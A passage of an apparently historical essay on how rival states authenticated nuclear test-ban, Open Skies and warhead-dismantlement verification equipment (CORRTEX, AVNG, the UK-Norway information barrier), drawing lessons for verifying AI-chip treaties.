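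The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the two experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive", and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use. This is weak evidence of how well CORRTEX worked, because the White House had been promoting it for years. The American team chose not to collect seismic data near the Soviet explosion, which Lamb attributes to Washington's strong preference for CORRTEX. Lamb thought seismic methods could be about as precise once a few measured explosions had calibrated the Soviet site, and would be much less intrusive.

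The Soviet Union accepted the cable, and the 1990 protocol let either country use it on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty finally came into force that December.

### What had been classified

The experiment did not require the United States to reveal a secret instrument. By 1988 Lamb could describe how CORRTEX worked in a published conference paper, including the formula and its constants. But all CORRTEX data from American tests remained classified, so Lamb had to illustrate the method with readings from an older cable technique, taken at a 62-kiloton explosion in granite.

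For the experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged seismic records of five large past tests each on 28 June 1988, with geological information and estimates of the yields. That year the United States also declassified the yields of five Nevada tests from 1979 to 1986, which ranged from 119 to 143 kilotons. These were presumably the five it had described to the Soviet Union, in which case it had little reason to keep the yields secret from anyone else.

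The Soviet Union learned nothing from this partial disclosure about how American weapons worked and little about how earlier ones had performed. But a Soviet engineer did not need the information Washington withheld to judge whether a cable and recorder were safe to admit. With the sealed module, the United States would be withholding the design of the inspection device itself.

### Two sets of everything

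The 1990 protocol gave the host the right to inspect the equipment "and every component thereof". At least a week before first delivering it, the inspecting state had to provide instructions, technical descriptions and specifications, including electrical diagrams of the equipment and block diagrams of the system. The host could then reject anything it considered a threat to its secrets or safety, as long as it explained in writing which characteristics were unacceptable. The inspecting state could modify the equipment and try again. Further checks took place around each test.

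| Stage | What the host could do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | Examine all equipment, using the diagrams supplied | 45 days to reply |
| Before a test | Choose one of two identical sets for use and examine the other alone | 30 days |
| At the test site | Reject late changes to the block diagram, with reasons | 1 day |
| After a test | Examine the used equipment alone | 30 days |

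The host wanted to open the equipment in private, but the inspecting state could not fully trust an instrument that its rival had held alone for a month. The duplicate sets let the host open one while the other stayed in sealed containers until the inspectors needed it. The host added its own seals to the set kept for the inspectors, who could check their seals and accompany the containers to the test site. Because the host chose between the sets after delivery, a bug hidden in only one had an even chance of being in the one it opened. A bug in both would certainly be in the opened set, but the host's engineers would have to recognise it.

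The host also mixed the sensing cables from both sets and divided them at random into two new sets before choosing one. It could cut up to 150 metres of cable from the other set and keep the pieces. It had to return everything else in its original condition, which ruled out grinding down a microchip to see its circuits.

The inspecting state had to send two sets of the main CORRTEX equipment but could choose to send only one set of seismic recorders. If it sent one, the host would examine the same recorders that the inspectors were about to use, and the inspecting state would accept the risk of tampering in return for a smaller shipment.

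The rules also limited what the inspectors could take home. After the explosion, staff from both countries entered the recording cabin together and recovered the data. The inspectors made two identical copies, the host picked one, and the inspectors kept the other. They then left the equipment with the host, which could wipe the equipment's memory before returning it. Anything the recorder had secretly stored would then be lost unless it was also in the copied data, which the host had too.

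These rules predate the thaw in Soviet-American relations. Wade traces them to the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, which covered explosions for purposes such as excavation. Under its procedures, the country carrying out the explosion would receive two sets of equipment, take them apart and decide which one the visiting inspectors could use. Wade recalls that the two governments spent heavily on equipment and procedures they never used.

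The 1990 version also saw little use. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, and the right to inspect applied only to tests at least 200 days after the treaty came into force. Moscow therefore never had to choose between two sets of American equipment for a test under the protocol. The United States kept testing until September 1992, so only Soviet or Russian equipment could have gone through the whole procedure. The protocol is good evidence of what two rivals were willing to sign, but there is much less evidence of how well their engineers could find a hidden function in 30 days.

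Some participants credited contact between the two sides rather than the equipment rules. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to meet American nuclear physicists, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history of cooperation between the two countries' laboratories. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, described both sides building trust step by step. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted agreements with Washington, so it is hard to know how much the right to open the boxes mattered by itself. Still, neither government relied on goodwill alone when writing the protocol.

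### Cameras under the Open Skies Treaty

Members of NATO and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, and it came into force in 2002. It let them fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. The state being photographed had to accept the cameras the treaty allowed, but it had reason to worry about anything else on board, such as a sharper camera or a receiver for military radio signals.

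The treaty permitted only a few types of sensor and limited how much detail each could record. Ordinary cameras could distinguish objects no smaller than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Every sensor also had to be commercially available to all the parties, so a suspicious government could buy the same model and take it apart. It did not need a rival to hand over a reference copy, and it could break the one it bought, whereas the test-ban protocol required equipment to be returned undamaged.

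A state that owns the same model of camera still can't be sure that the one on a particular aircraft is unmodified. Before a new type of aircraft or sensor could enter service, its owner had to invite all the other parties to a certification. Their experts received technical information, examined the aircraft and sensors on the ground, and then studied images taken in flight over marked targets to determine the lowest height at which each camera could operate without exceeding its limit.

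Further checks took place before each observation flight. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the observed state could inspect the aircraft to confirm that it was unarmed and carried only the agreed sensors, set to the agreed resolutions. The observed state could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself. This removed the danger of a foreign spying device, but the visitors then had to rely on cameras their rival had prepared, so the treaty let them inspect the aircraft.

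Russia's switch from film to digital cameras caused a dispute under the Open Skies Treaty. The detail in a film photograph depends mostly on the lens, the film and the aircraft's height, and a test flight can measure it. With a digital camera, it also depends on software that controls what is stored and at what resolution, and someone could change that software after certification. Digital images are also easier to enhance and search. In 2016 Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, warned Congress that the flights had become an important part of Russia's intelligence collection against the United States. Supporters of the treaty replied that digital cameras had to meet the same 30-centimetre limit as film, and that the United States was planning to adopt them too. The United States eventually accepted the Russian sensors.

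The argument resumed in September 2018, when experts from the treaty's members examined a new Russian aircraft, the Tu-214ON, and its digital equipment. Every delegation except the American one signed the certification. The United States reversed its decision within weeks, and the aircraft flew over American territory the following year. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, mainly citing Russian restrictions on flights over places such as Kaliningrad, and Russia left in 2021.

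The certification process therefore got Russian digital sensors approved despite serious opposition in Washington. The 2018 refusal shows that a government can withhold approval even after its experts have had full opportunity to examine the equipment. Haney objected mainly to how much Russia would learn from permitted photographs, a concern that inspecting the camera could not have resolved.

### Why cables and cameras are easier to examine than chips

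An engineer who cuts open a coaxial cable can see its metal core, insulation, metal shield and jacket, and a hidden transmitter would be visible as an extra part. A film camera is more complicated, but the shapes of its lens and shutter limit what they can do, and it behaves much the same on a test flight as on a real one. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, and its behaviour also depends on software and on data it received earlier. A backdoor could consist of a few altered circuits or a few lines of code.

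Some of the test-ban equipment was digital. The inspectors' cabins contained computers for recording and processing data, which could in principle have hidden something. The Soviet Union didn't need to understand every transistor in them, because its own switch controlled which signals reached the recorder and its staff kept an exact copy of the results. The latest CORRTEX recorder could store up to 4,000 readings, few enough to plot on a single sheet of paper. The measurement took a fraction of a second, after which the host could keep the recorder for a month and erase its memory. An AI module, by contrast, would run for months or years, connected to a network that was always in use.

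Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that on-site inspections under the American and Soviet treaties limiting nuclear weapons mostly involved simple measurement. For an agreement that relied on mechanisms built into AI chips, inspectors would also have to confirm that the mechanisms were present and intact. If engineers can develop secure inspection methods that protect private data, Baker expects the remaining worries to be no worse than those that states accepted in nuclear arms control, when they let inspectors and equipment near their secrets. The test-ban protocol partly supports this. It allowed a rival's recorder near a nuclear weapon, but only after the host had received the recorder's circuit diagrams, and a classified module would come without them.

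A host-controlled switch would be harder to use in a data centre. CORRTEX needed only the timing of the secret electromagnetic pulse, because the pulse and the useful signal arrived at different moments. A module that checks a training run by repeating part of it has to read the code and data that China wants to protect, so a switch that blocked everything sensitive would leave the module with nothing to check.

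## A Russian-built warhead detector for international inspectors

A detector that checks plutonium from a warhead also measures secret information. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began working out how international inspectors could use such a detector on surplus weapons material. Their project, the Trilateral Initiative, ended in 2002, but a Russian weapons laboratory later built the detector, called AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). Because Russia would have supplied AVNG for use on its own plutonium, the inspectors had more reason to worry about forged results than about spying.

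### A failed agreement to exchange secrets

Washington and Moscow had first considered sharing more information about their nuclear arsenals. In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to set up a working group on making nuclear reductions transparent and irreversible, and in September they agreed to exchange detailed figures on their stocks of warheads and weapons material. But, as Hafemeister explains in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars the US government from sharing "restricted data" about nuclear weapons with another country except for mutual defence. Congress amended the act so that officials could negotiate an Agreement for Cooperation with Russia, which would allow a limited exchange.

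In May 1995 the two presidents promised to seek this agreement "in the shortest possible time". Their *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (1995), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States, also said they would exchange no information until the arrangements were in force. That protected both countries, but it ruled out a small trial exchange that might have built some confidence first. Russia broke off the talks late that year, and they never resumed.

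Hafemeister passes on an explanation from Matthew Bunn, an American nuclear security specialist. The Russian government had inherited a deep reluctance to reveal nuclear secrets, many American officials were just as unwilling to open their own sites, and the United States never offered Russia much in return.

An information barrier could avoid the legal obstacle. If inspectors learn only whether an object passes an agreed test, they receive no restricted data, so Hafemeister thinks they would probably not need an Agreement for Cooperation. Scientists at the two countries' weapons laboratories kept working on such equipment after diplomatic talks stopped.

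### What the inspectors would check

According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021), Russia proposed the Trilateral Initiative, which began as a feasibility study. Each country would decide which weapons plutonium or uranium to declare surplus and then place it under permanent IAEA monitoring. In 1993 the United States had put 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA inspection, but it could withdraw this material at any time.

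Much of the surplus still had secret properties, and some of it was intact weapon parts. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the Initiative, warned that decades could pass before the two countries had converted it all into unclassified forms (Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). Inspectors would have to start before then to be of much use. They also could not be allowed to learn anything about weapon design, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. A leak to an inspector might therefore break the treaty.

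Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered asking inspectors to identify particular warhead models, or to follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles. They settled for an easier arrangement, in which inspectors would accept secret objects without trying to establish that they were warheads or warhead parts. A pass would mean that a container held a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but would not show whether anyone had dismantled a weapon.

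The parties also worked to an informal standard that Shea calls "the 1 percent solution". They thought that a state taking back about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change, so they planned their samples around that figure. If 1 per cent of the containers in a large store had false contents, inspectors would have to measure about 300 at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. Measuring that many would require a detector reliable enough for routine use.

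### From a sealed container to a red or green light

The working group first looked for a measurement that could not reveal anything secret but found none, though later designers returned to the idea. The group then chose to measure a few attributes, simple properties that an object either has or lacks, behind an information barrier. In *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), American, Russian and IAEA specialists describe the design they had provisionally agreed on.

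An operator puts the container into a shielded enclosure with two kinds of detector. One is a germanium crystal that records the energies of gamma rays. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the peaks in the record show whether plutonium is present and in what mixture of isotopes. The other detector counts neutrons. Some plutonium-240 nuclei split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so the number of neutrons arriving together indicates how much plutonium-240 there is. *Progress of the AVNG System* (2005) describes a counter with 164 tubes of helium-3 gas arranged in three rings around the container.

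Computers inside the barrier then combine the two measurements. Suppose the neutrons indicate 231 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6.6 per cent of the plutonium. Dividing 231 by 0.066 gives 3,500 grams of plutonium in total. For a real weapon part, the inspectors must not see any of these figures, since Russia classifies even the isotopic composition of its weapons plutonium. The computers have no hard drives and hold the data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Their programs are on chips that nobody can rewrite.

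The next step is to compare each result with a threshold that all the parties know. AVNG tested whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass was above 2 kilograms. The ratio threshold was 0.1 because weapons plutonium contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. The Initiative never fixed a single mass threshold and expected to set one for each storage site.

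Only the answers leave the barrier. They pass through a one-way link and appear as green or red lights. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power, which wipes the data. Shielding stops radio signals from getting in or out. The barrier also depends on rules for the people around it. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information*, point out that even a film badge, which records its wearer's radiation dose, could defeat the system if an inspector wore one into the measurement area.

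A threshold protects the secret only if it stays fixed. An inspector who could choose a new threshold for each measurement could find a mass between 0 and 4 kilograms to within about 4 grams in ten measurements. But a fixed threshold also allows some cheating. If a container should hold 4 kilograms of plutonium, a state could remove almost half of it and the light would still be green.

MacArthur and colleagues note that the inspected state mainly worries that the detector will fail an honestly declared container, while the inspectors mainly worry that it will pass a falsely declared one. Moving the detector's threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, so the parties have to agree on acceptable rates for both.

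### How inspectors could come to trust a closed box

Shea wrote in 2001 that each country would have to make the instruments for its own sites and certify that they could not be used for espionage. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, adds that a nuclear site has its own safety, environmental and security rules, which the host understands best. If the IAEA supplied the equipment instead, Mayhew writes, the host would examine it by undisclosed methods. The host might then never return the equipment, or might reject it without the written explanation that the 1990 test-ban protocol had required.

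The working group's answer was to have all three parties help design, make, test and authenticate the equipment. Even so, the IAEA could not use its normal authentication methods, and Shea called authentication the agency's most challenging task. The specialists proposed several checks, each of which could catch some kinds of cheating but miss others.

**Test sources.** Inspectors can measure unclassified plutonium of known mass and composition and check that the right lights come on. Langner and colleagues say that the best test objects would come from the stock awaiting inspection, but inspectors cannot examine those openly, and the unclassified substitutes may be quite unlike them. Correct lights therefore show that the device can measure plutonium but do not rule out a hidden switch. The specialists also considered an electronic simulator that mimics a detector's pulses. It would let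 inspectors try many more cases without relying on plutonium supplied by the host, but it would test only the electronics and software, not the detectors.

**Open and secure modes.** In secure mode, inspectors see only the lights. In open mode, which works only with unclassified objects, they can also see the gamma-ray record, the neutron counts and the calculated values. Open mode is useful only if the device works the same way in both modes. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG Authentication Features*, explain that AVNG had two computers for this reason. A control computer received signals from the door switches and from sensors that identified the type of container, while a measurement computer analysed the radiation. The link between them carried nothing from the control computer to the measurement computer, so the measurement computer received no signal indicating whether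 an object was classified.

The radiation could still act as such a signal. A host could put a trace of an unusual isotope in every container it wanted to pass, and write the measurement software to report a pass whenever that isotope's peak appeared. A one-way link would not prevent this. The control computer, which received the measurement computer's output and did have the information about the container, would need equally careful examination.

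The American prototypes also showed how hard it is to make the two modes behave alike. Langner and colleagues report that the prototypes had intermittent faults in secure mode that did not appear in open mode, and that engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode gave them no diagnostic information. A deliberate fault would have been at least as hard to trace, though nobody suggests that these were deliberate. The specialists considered giving the host a private display of error codes, which would have helped with repairs but given the inspectors another opening in the barrier to worry about.

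**Design documents.** Inspectors can read the circuit diagrams and source code to look for hidden features. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, recommend that they also rebuild the software from its source code, using the same compilers the makers used, and confirm that the result matches the installed program. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions, and one rigged by the host could add the same backdoor to both copies, which would still match. Documents are also evidence only of what the makers intended, so somebody has to compare them with the hardware. Photographs can show whether the right chips are on a circuit board, but not what is inside the chips.

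Russia shared AVNG's design but kept the measurements secret. Thron and colleagues say that both sides wrote the specifications together and that American specialists reviewed the project from the concept to the finished system. Its builders assembled the special electronics from standard modules with well-defined functions, which are easier to understand than custom circuits.

**Random selection.** Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool. The host makes more modules than it needs, and the inspectors pick one for the detector and another to take home and examine. If every module had the same backdoor, the inspectors would still have to recognise it, as with the duplicate sets under the test-ban protocol. The host also has an advantage because the inspectors never have the last private access to the equipment before a secret measurement. MacArthur and colleagues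 warn that the detector and computers may stay classified even after the secret object has gone.

Seals and cameras can help inspectors tell whether anyone has opened the equipment between visits, but they cannot reveal a feature that was already there when the inspectors fitted the seals. Thron and colleagues conclude that authentication generally cannot produce absolute confidence and has to rely on many partial measures. Kouzes and colleagues also expect that confidence will never reach 100 per cent, and that the cost will rise ever more steeply as the required confidence increases.

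### An American detector shown to Russian experts

American laboratories built two prototypes before work on AVNG began. They showed the first at an Initiative workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999. In August 2000 they demonstrated the second there to a Russian delegation, outside the Initiative but with many of the same people. The second prototype measured six attributes.

| Attribute | Threshold at Los Alamos |
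|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma-ray peaks clearly above background |
| Weapons-grade plutonium | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams |
| Age | Older than 1 January 1997 |
| Metal and not oxide | No combined gamma-ray and neutron evidence of oxide |
| Symmetry | No bank of neutron detectors more than 15 per cent from the average |

The mass threshold was based on the United States' earlier public disclosure that every American weapon core containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. The last two attributes were meant to distinguish something like a weapon part from plutonium in another form. Together the six tests were stricter than the Initiative's three, but passing them still could not prove that an object came from a weapon.

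The Americans wanted to convince the visitors that the barrier protected secrets and that an inspecting state could fully authenticate such a system. They first measured two unclassified samples in open mode. One was an uneven arrangement of metal plates that contained too much plutonium-240 to be weapons-grade, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode and measured a component of an actual nuclear weapon.

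Next the Russian delegation chose one of the unclassified samples, the oxide, for another measurement, this time in secure mode. It chose the oxide so it could compare the lights with what it had seen in open mode. The Americans also showed that the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier. After turning the system off, they invited the visitors to approach the equipment and question the engineers.

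The demonstration gave the Russian visitors more than a performance test, but much less than the month of private examination that the test-ban protocol allowed, and they had no duplicate to take home. It did show that the United States would put a real weapon component inside a detector with Russian experts in the room. A Russian laboratory later built a similar detector, which suggests that the Russians found the idea acceptable, although American money also made that easier.

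### The Russian detector at Sarov

American, Russian and IAEA specialists took part in the initial design of the AVNG detector (Smith and MacArthur, 2019, *AVNG*). The United States paid for it, and VNIIEF, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built it. VNIIEF put the detectors in what was essentially a shielded room, whereas the Americans had used shielded boxes. VNIIEF also relied more than the Americans on software to control access to information. Luke thought the two countries' information barriers were similar mainly because they had to protect the same kind of information.

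The complete system was ready in 2009, after delays caused by staff turnover, budgets and policymakers' decisions. In the early stages the specialists met twice a year and held monthly conference calls, but Luke thought they should have communicated more.

VNIIEF demonstrated AVNG to American and Russian observers over three days in June 2009 (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010, *AVNG System Demonstration*). The Americans sat in a conference room outside the secure area that held the detector. They followed the work by telephone in the morning and watched a video of it in the afternoon, with Russian experts there to answer questions.

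The Americans took steps to check that the video was genuine. Each morning they gave the Russians an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also asked by telephone for someone to smile and wave at the camera, and later saw this in the video. These precautions would have made it hard to substitute an old recording, but they could not show what was happening inside the computers.

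The test plutonium had gone through its own checks. Russia had made four sources at its Mayak plant and certified their mass and composition. A second Russian institute then measured them, and American specialists confirmed that its data agreed with the certificates. The institute sealed the sources in containers, and the participants checked the seals at Sarov. The demonstration used three of the four, which should have produced these lights:

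| Source | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

Kondratov and colleagues report that every measurement gave the correct pattern. AVNG was also correct for an "imitator", a container of californium and europium that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but held no plutonium. They do not describe a measurement of the fourth source, which would have been a harder test because its mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.10 were almost exactly on the two thresholds.

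AVNG's sensors treated a container's contents as unclassified if they detected a groove in its side. On the third day, the operators measured the 1-kilogram source with the high ratio in open mode. They then filled in the groove so that AVNG would treat the same container as classified, removed the external monitor, set the alarms and measured it again. If VNIIEF had rigged the device to show green lights whenever it was in secure mode, this test would have exposed it, because the source should fail two of the three checks. The test would not have exposed a hidden switch that responded only to real weapon parts, and AVNG did not measure any during the demonstration.

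The operators also tried to make the system fail. They opened the door to the electronics during a secure measurement, opened the neutron counter during another, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power at the circuit breaker. AVNG shut down as intended. At the Americans' request, they ran a calibration with an empty container, which correctly failed.

Thron and colleagues reported that the American observers became more confident that AVNG worked as designed. The five of them, three from American weapons laboratories and two from VNIIEF, were judging their own project. Luke, who worked at one of the American laboratories, was more reserved and said that joint measurements on plutonium standards were "not the ideal solution" for authentication. Mayhew notes that Russian security officials were also satisfied. Those officials had to decide instead whether the device would protect Russia's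 secrets, and they could examine it freely.

### Why the Initiative never took effect

The Initiative had ended almost seven years before the Sarov demonstration. It had seemed close to success in September 2001, when the American energy secretary, his Russian counterpart and the head of the IAEA committed their organisations to completing a verification agreement. Shea says that by November the two countries were about to agree a model text. They had also largely settled how inspections would begin at a Russian store at Mayak and an American one in South Carolina.

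Shea blames the change of government in both countries. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had adopted a disarmament programme in 2000 that included the Initiative, but George W. Bush's administration did not support the programme. Vladimir Putin's administration was less enthusiastic than Yeltsin's had been. A separate agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium had already drawn attention away. In September 2002 the governments declared the study complete. In a later summary, Shea wrote that they had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Mayhew thinks the modest label of feasibility study made the Initiative easier to start and also easier to abandon.

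In its final report, the working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. This was optimistic for 2002. The laboratories had still been arranging contracts for AVNG the previous autumn, so the IAEA had no finished device to authenticate, and the working group had developed its method for plutonium but not for uranium. Mayhew lists authentication as one of three problems still open when the Initiative ended. The other two were that the parties had not agreed when material would be so hard to recover for weapons that monitoring could stop, and that they had no official cost estimate, though an unofficial one was $10 million a year.

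Mayhew believes the parties could probably have solved these problems with more time. That seems plausible for the cost, which was small compared with the billions both countries expected to spend on disposing of their plutonium. Authentication is less certain, because the inspectors' confidence would have depended on how much private access Russia gave them to the equipment. The governments had political reasons for stopping, and nothing suggests they stopped because AVNG had failed a test. But AVNG has not passed the most important test, because the IAEA would still have to authenticate it before using it and has never had to decide whether a Russian-built detector was good enough.

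## Measuring devices built jointly by Britain and Norway

Russian engineers built AVNG while American specialists reviewed their work. Britain and Norway shared the work more evenly when they began designing an information barrier together in 2007. Their project, the UK-Norway Initiative, also explored whether a state without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could help check that a nuclear-armed state, such as Britain, was dismantling its warheads. No nuclear-armed state and non-nuclear state had tried this together before, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the project's paper for a conference of Non-Proliferation Treaty members.

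The two countries are NATO allies, and no treaty required Britain to dismantle warheads in front of inspectors. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, traces the British research partly to domestic politics. Tony Blair's Labour government wanted to keep nuclear weapons, and work on verification gave it something to offer Labour members who wanted to give them up. Neither Britain nor Norway stood to gain anything by rigging the equipment, so their experience shows how well joint design works in easy conditions.

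### A detector with two sets of designers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so the engineers had to limit what they discussed. They began with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal used in medicine and industry, as a stand-in for plutonium.

The British-Norwegian device paired a germanium detector with an electronic unit that showed a green or red light and then deleted the data. In 2009 Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype, and Norwegian laboratories built another from the same design.

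The electronic unit ran on batteries and had separate modules built from standard commercial parts. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. After a measurement, they might be able to check every module except the one that had processed the data. This exception is a problem because that module controls which light comes on.

The partners later adapted the device to plutonium. Like AVNG, it checked whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, but it did not measure mass. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes 2012 tests at Dounreay, Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams. The team then improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

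The team also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is a fairly readable programming language, but it needs a compiler, which inspectors would also have to check. Assembly code largely avoids that problem because it corresponds almost line by line to the machine's own instructions, but it is longer and much harder to follow.

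In 2016 the partners published the complete design online, including the software and performance data. They had always described the device as a research tool, and Plant notes that it has not been central to later work, but publication let other people look for mistakes. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, reanalysed measurements from the project's own plutonium samples. In preliminary results, they found discrepancies in how the program fitted curves to the gamma-ray peaks. They also thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation.

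Ole Reistad had taken part in the Initiative. Engineers from two friendly governments had written the software together and hidden nothing in it from each other, yet there were still faults to find several years later. These were presumably honest mistakes, and a skilled designer would make a deliberate fault harder to find.

### Three mock inspections

For its exercises, the Initiative invented a treaty between Torland, which had ten "Odin" nuclear bombs left, and Luvania, which had none. Luvanian inspectors would follow one bomb through dismantlement. The first two exercises took place in Norway in December 2008 and June 2009. The countries reversed their real roles, so Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons played the inspectors. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60.

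In 2009 the host supplied all the equipment for the dismantlement area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors glued their own glitter in a random pattern onto each of the host's seals. They photographed the pattern and later switched quickly between old and new pictures on their own computer, so any change would stand out. The method worked well, though some seals peeled off painted walls and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. The jointly designed detector correctly showed a green light all four times they used it.

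The inspectors reported "a high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. But nobody had authenticated the host's equipment; the players assumed that both sides had already approved it. A green light also could not show that the object was an Odin bomb, or a bomb at all. The UK-Norway Initiative acknowledged that it had not solved this difficulty, which specialists call the initialisation problem. American researchers had met the same problem in the 1960s and, according to Plant, concluded that inspectors would almost certainly have to see some of a weapon's design.

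The third exercise, in December 2010, took place at a British Atomic Weapons Establishment site, with Norwegians as the inspectors. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), an account of the exercise, reports that the hosts refused to provide maps or building plans. They let in four inspectors at a time for 75 minutes, much of which the inspectors spent changing into protective clothing. The hosts also kept the construction of the weapon's container secret, so the inspectors could not judge how well a seal or detector would work on it.

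This time the inspectors finished with a "low level of confidence" in their results, according to the partners' slides for a meeting in Vienna, also titled *The United Kingdom* (2012). This was partly because they had less information than the 2009 team. The hosts' behaviour probably also contributed, since the 2009 team had listed Torland's "exemplary" cooperation among the reasons for its confidence. Cooperation makes an inspection easier, but it is not evidence that a detector works as claimed.

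In 2015 the UK-Norway Initiative distinguished trust from confidence, using definitions from researchers at King's College London. Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, while confidence comes from evidence. Inspectors who get to know their hosts may confuse the two. The partners concluded that verification must produce high confidence however little the two states trust each other.

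None of the exercises could test whether their methods would convince a rival state. Even the hosts who were unhelpful in the 2010 exercise were allies following instructions, and they had no warhead to hide. *The UK*, a UK-Norway Initiative report on a 2011 workshop in London, records a comment by delegates from 12 non-nuclear states that real inspections might be more hostile. The delegates also widely agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development.

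The exercises improved the partners' understanding of each other. Norwegian participants told Plant that the 2010 exercise was a turning point because it convinced them that British security objections were genuine. Plant judged that the first few years produced more mutual understanding than serious technical progress.

Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States held a more realistic exercise at a former British nuclear weapons base in 2017 but have published no detailed report on it. Britain also held a technical exchange with China's nuclear weapons laboratory in 2014, at the laboratory's site in Mianyang. Knowing how that exchange went would be much more useful, since China is not a British ally, but almost nothing else about it is public.

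### Who last had the device alone

Joint design gives both states full knowledge of a device's design, but they still have to know that the unit in front of them matches it. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, suggests treating equipment, even an ordinary commercial product, as supplied by whichever side last had sole control of it. If engineers from both countries design a detector and the host then keeps it in a locked room overnight, the inspecting state should treat it as the host's detector.

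The 2010 exercise showed how easily custody of seals can fail. The inspectors chose two sets at random from the host's stock. They took one set away and tested it to destruction. The hosts held the other in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight. Even within this single visit, both sides lost sight of the seals at times before the hosts fitted them.

According to Plant, finding equipment that both sides can trust is a fundamental problem that has limited the use of verification technology in treaties. New START, the 2010 American-Russian treaty, used only fairly crude radiation detectors. Inspectors could use them to confirm that an area contained no radioactive source, but not that an object was a warhead.

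If the inspecting state can't watch a device continuously, it has to compare the finished unit with the agreed design. Brotz describes how this might work for a circuit board. Engineers turn a list of permitted functions into a circuit diagram, then a list of connections, a physical layout and finally the board. At each stage, inspectors check that the new version keeps every function of the previous one and adds none.

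Some of these checks can be exact, such as using software to compare an installed program with an approved copy bit by bit. But inspectors can't compare a circuit diagram with a list of functions that way. They have to work out what the circuit does, and Brotz says many of the tools for this are still research projects or don't exist.

A cheat would choose the stage with the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 99 per cent of hidden functions at each of the first three stages but only 60 per cent at the last, someone who added a function at the last stage would have a 40 per cent chance of success, because the earlier checks would already have taken place. Brotz proposes measuring the tools' reliability by running them on deliberately altered designs. This would be useful, but would measure only how well the tools catch the kinds of alteration that the testers think of.

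Simpler equipment gives a cheat fewer places to hide something. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues propose replacing the usual microprocessor with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of small logic blocks that engineers connect into the circuits they need by loading a file. An FPGA has fewer unnecessary functions than a microprocessor for an attacker to exploit, though somebody still has to check the chip itself.

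In a talk to a Norwegian study group in June 2007, Tolk recommended buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary would not know which ones to alter. Where practical, the buyer should get enough critical chips for the whole inspection programme from one production batch. These steps protect a state from its suppliers but do little to reassure its rival. A chip that the host buys anonymously and then stores alone still counts as host-supplied under Brotz's rule.

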